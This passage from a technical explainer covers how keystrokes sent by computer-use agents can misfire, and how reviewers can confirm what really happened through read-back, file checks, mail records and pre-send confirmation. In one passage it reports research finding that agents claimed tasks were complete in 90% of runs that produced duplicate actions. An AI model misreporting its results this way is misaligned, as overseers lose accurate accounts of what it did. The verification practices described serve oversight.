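The log is the same in all five cases, and Enter may submit the order immediately. The correct result in the last row is partly luck. Browsers often select a field's contents when someone reaches it with Tab, so a developer who tested the handler that way on Linux might never notice the problem.

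On a Mac, the shortcut works, which can do more damage. If an agent uses `type` to add a sentence to a long document in an online editor, the handler first deletes the whole document. A reviewer who reads "Types text" in the documentation would expect the old text to still be there.

The model can send a `triple_click` request to select the old text. The sample handler accepts this request but has no code to carry it out and prints no warning. The field therefore doesn't get focus, and whatever the model types next changes the field that already had it. In the order form, the quantity could stay at 12 while the delivery address becomes "5".

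Records from Google's legacy model can also be misread because the documentation and the sample handler treat the old `type_text_at` action differently. According to the documentation, the harness presses Enter and clears the field unless the request turns these steps off. The sample handler presses Enter only if the request explicitly enables this, and it always tries to clear the field. If a legacy request doesn't specify whether to press Enter, a reviewer who follows the documentation would conclude that the agent submitted the form, although this handler never pressed the key.

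Clearing a field can also interfere with the typing that follows. Some web pages replace an input field with a new one when it becomes empty. In quanru's browser test for Midscene, the page did this about 250 milliseconds after Midscene cleared the field. The first characters went to the old field, so "Hello" arrived as "llo". Typing more slowly doesn't solve this, because it gives the page more time to replace the field. The fix from quanru waits for the page to stop changing before it types.

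In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex in-app browser X composer repeatedly fails with clipboard/editor state*, a user described a similar problem with replacing text. The user had OpenAI's agent Codex draft replies on the social network X, then checked and posted them. Codex sometimes added the new draft to the old one or duplicated the old text. A log entry with the new draft wouldn't show that the reply box still contained the old one.

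In *fix(helpers): press_key supports keyboard shortcuts (suppress char + canonical code/vk)*, sauravpanda (2026) found that Browser Use's keyboard function also sent the plain letter with shortcuts such as Ctrl+A. Suppose a field contains "abc" with the cursor at the end. If the agent presses Ctrl+A and types "x", the field should contain only "x". If Chrome carries out the shortcut and also types the letter, the result is "ax". If Chrome only types the letter, the result is "abcax". The bug description mentions both behaviours. immanuwell (2026) tried this sequence in Chrome and reported that it didn't select the text cleanly before the fix.

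With Ctrl+S, the same bug could save the document and then add an "s", or add the "s" without saving. A stray letter at the cursor is therefore a sign that a shortcut went wrong, especially if the log contains no request to type it.

To reveal an expansion, the harness should store the keys it sends next to the request. For the order form, the entry could contain these two lines:

```
requested:  type "5", press Enter
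delivered:  Meta+A, Backspace, 5, Enter
```

A reviewer who knows that the browser ran on Linux can see from the second line that the quantity may be wrong. If the log contains only the first line, the reviewer needs the handler's code from the day of the session, because a developer may have corrected the shortcut since.

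## Checking the effect of a keystroke

In the email example, the log lists Ctrl+Enter at 14:03:22 with the acknowledgement "OK", and the next frame shows the inbox. If Gmail's expected "Message sent" notice is missing from that frame, the reviewer needs other evidence, such as the Sent folder.

Read-back means getting this evidence from the application itself. Let g(s) be the answer to a question about the computer's state s, such as which messages are in the Sent folder. The answer can settle whether key k worked only if it would have been different had the key done nothing:

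g(T(s, k)) ≠ g(s)

A screenshot shows only what is visible on the screen, so it looks the same whether or not a hidden change took place. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet total that looks identical whether the cell holds a formula or a typed number. A program can determine which it is by opening the file.

An agent's statements don't confirm that a keystroke worked. In Sun and colleagues' verifier, file contents and frames from after an action can establish that it worked. The agent's claim to have finished and frames from before the action can only suggest where to look.

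### A fresh screenshot

The weakest check is to capture the screen again after the application has had time to react. It works with any program that has a window, and it catches obvious failures such as a reply box that is still open. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), by a team at Huawei, describes a harness that returns a new screenshot of the target window after every successful click or keystroke. The harness sends the input only if it can bring that window to the front.

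A judge that relies on screenshots can mistake a working keystroke for a failed one. *EchoPath* (2026) uses a model that compares the frames before and after each step and is instructed to report "blocked" when the screen is unchanged. Without other evidence, the model would report a successful Ctrl+C or Ctrl+S as blocked. Repeating either shortcut is harmless, but an agent that repeats a deletion could remove something else.

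### Reading the field or the page

The accessibility tree or the structure of a web page usually contains the exact text of a field, including any part scrolled out of view. Reading the reply box just before Ctrl+Enter would show whether it contained "Approved" or "DeclineApproved".

The right text in a field doesn't show that anyone submitted it. *ComponentBench* (2026), a set of tests for computer-use agents, therefore checks the state after the agent has committed its changes. In one task, the agent has to filter a table of invoices to show only late payments in euros. The two filter settings don't count until the agent clicks that table's Apply button.

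The accessibility tree can be incomplete. According to Cua's *Modality Test Suite & Harnesses*, the tree for the Mac's Calculator leaves out the result, so an agent that reads only the tree can press the buttons but can't read the answer.

### Reading the file or the application's data

A program can check whether Ctrl+S worked by reading the file from disk. The Huawei harness does this, and it also counts the agent's edits in each window since the last save shortcut to warn the model about unsaved work. The counter resets to zero when the agent presses the shortcut, whether or not the application saved anything, so only reading the file can confirm the save.

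Yang and colleagues' harness runs a separate check before the agent may finish. The checking model receives the task and access to the machine, but not the agent's account of what it did. In one run, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A file in the Downloads folder contained all of them, but the checking model found only 8 in the calendar's data.

A check has to cover the content of a file or record as well as its existence. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) check that an invoice was recorded by comparing the invoice number and amount instead of only looking for a new row.

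Even this check misses some errors. Yang and colleagues' checker examined 76 runs with imperfect results and passed 68 of them. In most of these, the agent had entered a wrong value or misread the instruction, and the checker had no independent source for the right answer. Checking only whether Ctrl+S saved certain text to a file is easier, because the log or an earlier frame shows the expected text.

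Reading the computer's state can also change it. Sun and colleagues' verifier reads the clipboard last because doing so changes the screen. It also compares the stored data before and after its checks to make sure the checks didn't alter it.

### Checking the receiving system

The best evidence that an email arrived is on the recipient's side. A message in the Sent folder shows that the account sent it, but not that it arrived. The mail server's record can show that the recipient's server accepted it. The recipient's mailbox would show whether it arrived, though few reviewers can look there, and a spam filter may have moved the message.

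These records can lag behind the event. For *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built a simulated mail service for testing agents, where searches of sent mail miss anything from the last two minutes. In Gmail, the agent could also click Undo for a few seconds after sending. These problems affect an agent that checks immediately, but not a reviewer who looks the next day.

Finding nothing is therefore weaker evidence than finding the message. Sun and colleagues' rules for checking a live machine reflect this difference. One reading of stored data can confirm a requirement, but rejecting it takes two separate checks.

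The receiving system may not show who acted. If a colleague's request went to a shared mailbox, a coworker could have answered it, so the reviewer has to compare the time and text of the reply with the log.

### What cua-driver reports

cua-driver returns a verdict on the effect of each action. Cua lists five:

| Verdict | Meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| `confirmed` | The driver read the result back through the accessibility interface | Don't repeat the action |
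| `unverifiable` | The driver delivered the input but couldn't establish its effect | Check the application |
| `suspected_noop` | The action ran but almost certainly did nothing | Check, then try another method |
| `partial` | Only part of the action went through | Find out which part before continuing |
| `refused` | The driver declined to carry out the action | Read the reason it returned |

A separate field, `verified`, is true only after an accessibility read-back, in which the driver acts on a particular element and can then read its new value or state from the application. Key events can't be checked this way. On Linux, the driver can verify text it inserts into an editable field, but not key presses or shortcuts. In a desktop mail program that isn't built from web pages, it could report the inserted text "Approved" as `confirmed` and Ctrl+Enter as `unverifiable`, even if the email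 was sent. In Gmail, both would be `unverifiable`, because reading text back from a web page doesn't prove that the page registered it.

According to Cua's *Week of June 29, 2026* (2026), the driver used to assume that typing and several other actions had succeeded, but these actions now return either a verified success or an explicit unverified state. Older recordings therefore need more caution.

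#### Fields that echo text

Some applications display a value that they haven't applied. Many web pages keep two copies of a field's text, one in the field itself and one in the page's code, and use the second copy when someone submits the form. The page updates that copy when the browser signals that someone has typed. If a tool writes into the field without triggering the signal, the new text appears on the screen and in the accessibility tree, but the copy in the page's code still has the old text.

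Cua found this in tests when the driver set the value of a field in a web page on a Mac. In the forum post *Cursor Browser (Browser Tab) doesn't work well with React Input*, a user describes a similar fault with React, a widely used library for building web pages. The field's state changed when someone typed by hand, but not when Cursor's agent typed.

cua-driver therefore reports such writes as `unverifiable` for web content and for two kinds of desktop application: those built with Electron, which uses web pages, and those built with Catalyst, which adapts iPad apps for the Mac. Other applications can mislead it too. In the Mac's System Settings, the driver wrote text into a search field in a background window and reported success. The text appeared, but the search never ran.

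#### How Cua tests the driver

Cua tests its driver on applications that display the input they have registered. When the driver types "typed-by-cua" into a text field, the application copies the text it received to a separate label, and the test reads the label instead of the field. The test fails if the text appears in the field but the application didn't register it.

A test of a background action requires both this change in the application's state and that the focus and mouse pointer stay where they were.

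For a Tab press, the main suite asserts no effect. None of its labels records which element has the focus, so the test can't tell a Tab that worked from one that did nothing. This matters for an agent that reaches the Send button with Tab and then presses Enter, because the suite's results are no evidence that the focus moved. (A separate test on Linux does check some keys: it types `3*4=` into a calculator and expects 12. An earlier version of the driver left out Shift and typed 8 for `*`, which would have produced `384=`.)

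Cua's *Verify a desktop action* includes an example developers can copy, in which a script types a random value, such as `cua-2ca7d7cc81`, into a page served from the same computer and submits it. The script then polls the page's server for the text it has received and reports success only when that exact value appears. Because the value is random, text from an earlier run can't pass the test. If the driver's response doesn't arrive in time, the script checks the server instead of typing again, and the run fails if the value isn't there.

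An agent can't put a random code into a business email, but the recipient, conversation, text and time together usually identify one message just as well.

### UiPath's check of typed text

UiPath, which makes software for automating office work, builds a check into its typing action. The developer specifies the text the field should contain afterwards, or an element that should appear, disappear or change. The software then waits for that result, by default for up to 10 seconds.

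Here the developer defines success for each step, so the check can look for a change elsewhere on the screen. For Ctrl+Enter, the developer could require the reply box to disappear. That would catch a keystroke that did nothing, but the box also disappears when someone discards the message. A check for expected text can also pass if the field only displays it. UiPath's documentation describes a related problem. Some applications don't register simulated typing without an extra event, so the software sends one afterward by default.

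If the expected result doesn't appear, UiPath repeats the action by default. With plain text this is usually safe, because UiPath empties the field before typing. But the text can include special keys such as Enter. If Enter submits a form and the page then clears the field, UiPath won't find the expected text and could submit the form again.

### The danger of trying again

Suppose an agent sends 100 replies, each attempt works 95% of the time, and the agent can't confirm any of them. If it rewrites and resends every reply to be safe, about 90 will arrive twice, and only about five that had failed will be delivered. If it only presses Ctrl+Enter again, it is less likely to send a duplicate because the reply box has usually closed, but the keystroke goes to whatever now has focus.

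Checking the Sent folder before resending helps a great deal, but only if the folder is up to date. If 10% of the sent messages haven't appeared there when the agent looks, about 15 replies will seem to be missing, of which five failed and the rest are late. If the agent resends all 15, about two thirds of them will be duplicates.

Li measured this problem with simulated services that agents call directly instead of through a keyboard. When an action took effect but the response was lost, the strongest models almost always checked before retrying and produced duplicates in only 0.5% of runs. When the action took effect 90 seconds after the request, their checks found nothing and they produced duplicates in 56% of runs. Across all models, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

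The strongest models duplicated 31% of actions when the record they checked was out of date, but 13% when there was no record. Without a record, they duplicated fewer actions because they usually asked a person.

Waiting before the check works if the maximum delay is known. With the 90-second delay, waiting at least two minutes after the request before checking raised the share of runs with exactly one effect from 39% to 99%. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, a one-hour wait reached only 84%. Li also proves that checking alone can't rule out a duplicate if a request can take effect after the agent stops waiting.

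Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, consider a retry justified when either there is proof that the first attempt didn't take effect or the request carries an idempotency key, a code that lets the service recognise a repeat and ignore it. Ctrl+Enter carries no such code, so an agent needs proof that the first press didn't take effect before pressing it again.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues implemented the first condition as an automated check that returns true, false or unknown, and allowed another attempt only after "false". This reduced the share of runs with duplicate effects from 72% to 20% in a task that required exactly one welcome message and had frequent simulated faults. The remaining duplicates show that a check can return "false" too early.

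Nous Research gives its agent a similar rule for cua-driver. After an `unverifiable` verdict, the agent must inspect the application again before it retries, even if the driver recommends another method.

### Settling the email and other actions

The reviewer opens the Sent folder and finds one reply in the right conversation, with the text "Approved" and the time 14:03. The log contains a single Ctrl+Enter at that time, and nobody else was using the account, so that keystroke sent the reply. The mail server's record shows that the colleague's server accepted the message two seconds later. If the colleague still can't find it, the reviewer can check the colleague's spam folder or mail rules rather than the agent's session.

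If the Sent folder had been empty and "Approved" had been in Drafts, the reviewer would have concluded that the reply had not been sent. Someone could then have sent it without risking a duplicate.

The same approach works for the other actions:

| Action | What the frames show | What the log shows | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | The message window closes | Ctrl+Enter | The Sent folder; for delivery, the mail server's record |
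| Delete an email | The row disappears | Delete, Shift+Delete or another key | The trash and archive folders, or the server's record of the deletion |
| Undo an edit | Often the same text as before the edit | The number of Ctrl+Z presses | The document's contents compared with an earlier copy |
| Save a document | Often no change | Ctrl+S | The contents and modification time of the file |
| Enter a password | Dots or nothing | Ideally the name of the stored password | The account name after login, or the site's sign-in record |
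| Run `rm -f march.pdf` | The command and a new prompt, or nothing | Keystrokes or a shell request | An audit record of the deletion, or folder listings from before and after |

### Time, access and privacy

Checking every keystroke would slow an agent down and fill its context with readings. According to Tessl's *cua-driver*, a copy of Cua's instructions for agents, a full reading of a window is about 42,000 characters, while a search for one control returns about 2,000. The instructions recommend checking after meaningful changes and before finishing, not after every action. In the email example, this means checking after Ctrl+Enter but not after the click.

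The stronger checks need more access. Anyone using the mail account can open its Sent folder, but usually only an administrator can read the server's log. Giving the agent that access would also let it see records of everyone else's mail. A separate program with read-only access could instead search the log for one message and return only whether it exists, its time and its identifier.

Saving only the result of a check, instead of everything the check read, helps protect privacy. A screenshot of the Sent folder could show a dozen unrelated subject lines, and a copy of the whole accessibility tree could include the text of other messages.

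### Confirmation inside a batch

A check after Ctrl+Enter is too late to stop an email that shouldn't be sent. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for checking actions beforehand and blocking any that can't be verified, even if this causes some false alarms. These checks test whether the action will do what the request specifies, but a person still needs to judge whether the request is a good idea.

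In the email batch, a person can't check the reply before the agent has typed it, and by the end of the batch the email has gone. To follow the advice from Anthropic to ask for confirmation before each consequential action, the harness has to pause after the typing:

```
click the reply box
type "Approved"
    harness: read the recipient, the text and the focused field
    harness: show them to a person and wait for an answer
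    harness: read all three again
press Ctrl+Enter
    harness: look for the reply in the Sent folder
```

The second reading matters because, while the harness waits, a pop-up could take the focus or someone could edit the reply. If the person declines, the harness can treat Ctrl+Enter as a failed action and skip the rest of the batch. The word "Approved" stays in the reply box, where a later Ctrl+Enter could send it, so the agent or the person should discard the draft.

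The harness also needs a rule for which keys require a pause. The rule should take into account both the key and the focused control, and it should apply to the keys the harness is about to deliver rather than to the model's request. A list of shortcuts such as Ctrl+Enter and Shift+Delete alone would miss an Enter pressed while the Send button has focus, or one that the harness adds after typing. If the model writes a script, the rule belongs in the function that presses the keys, because it may not be clear in advance which lines will run.
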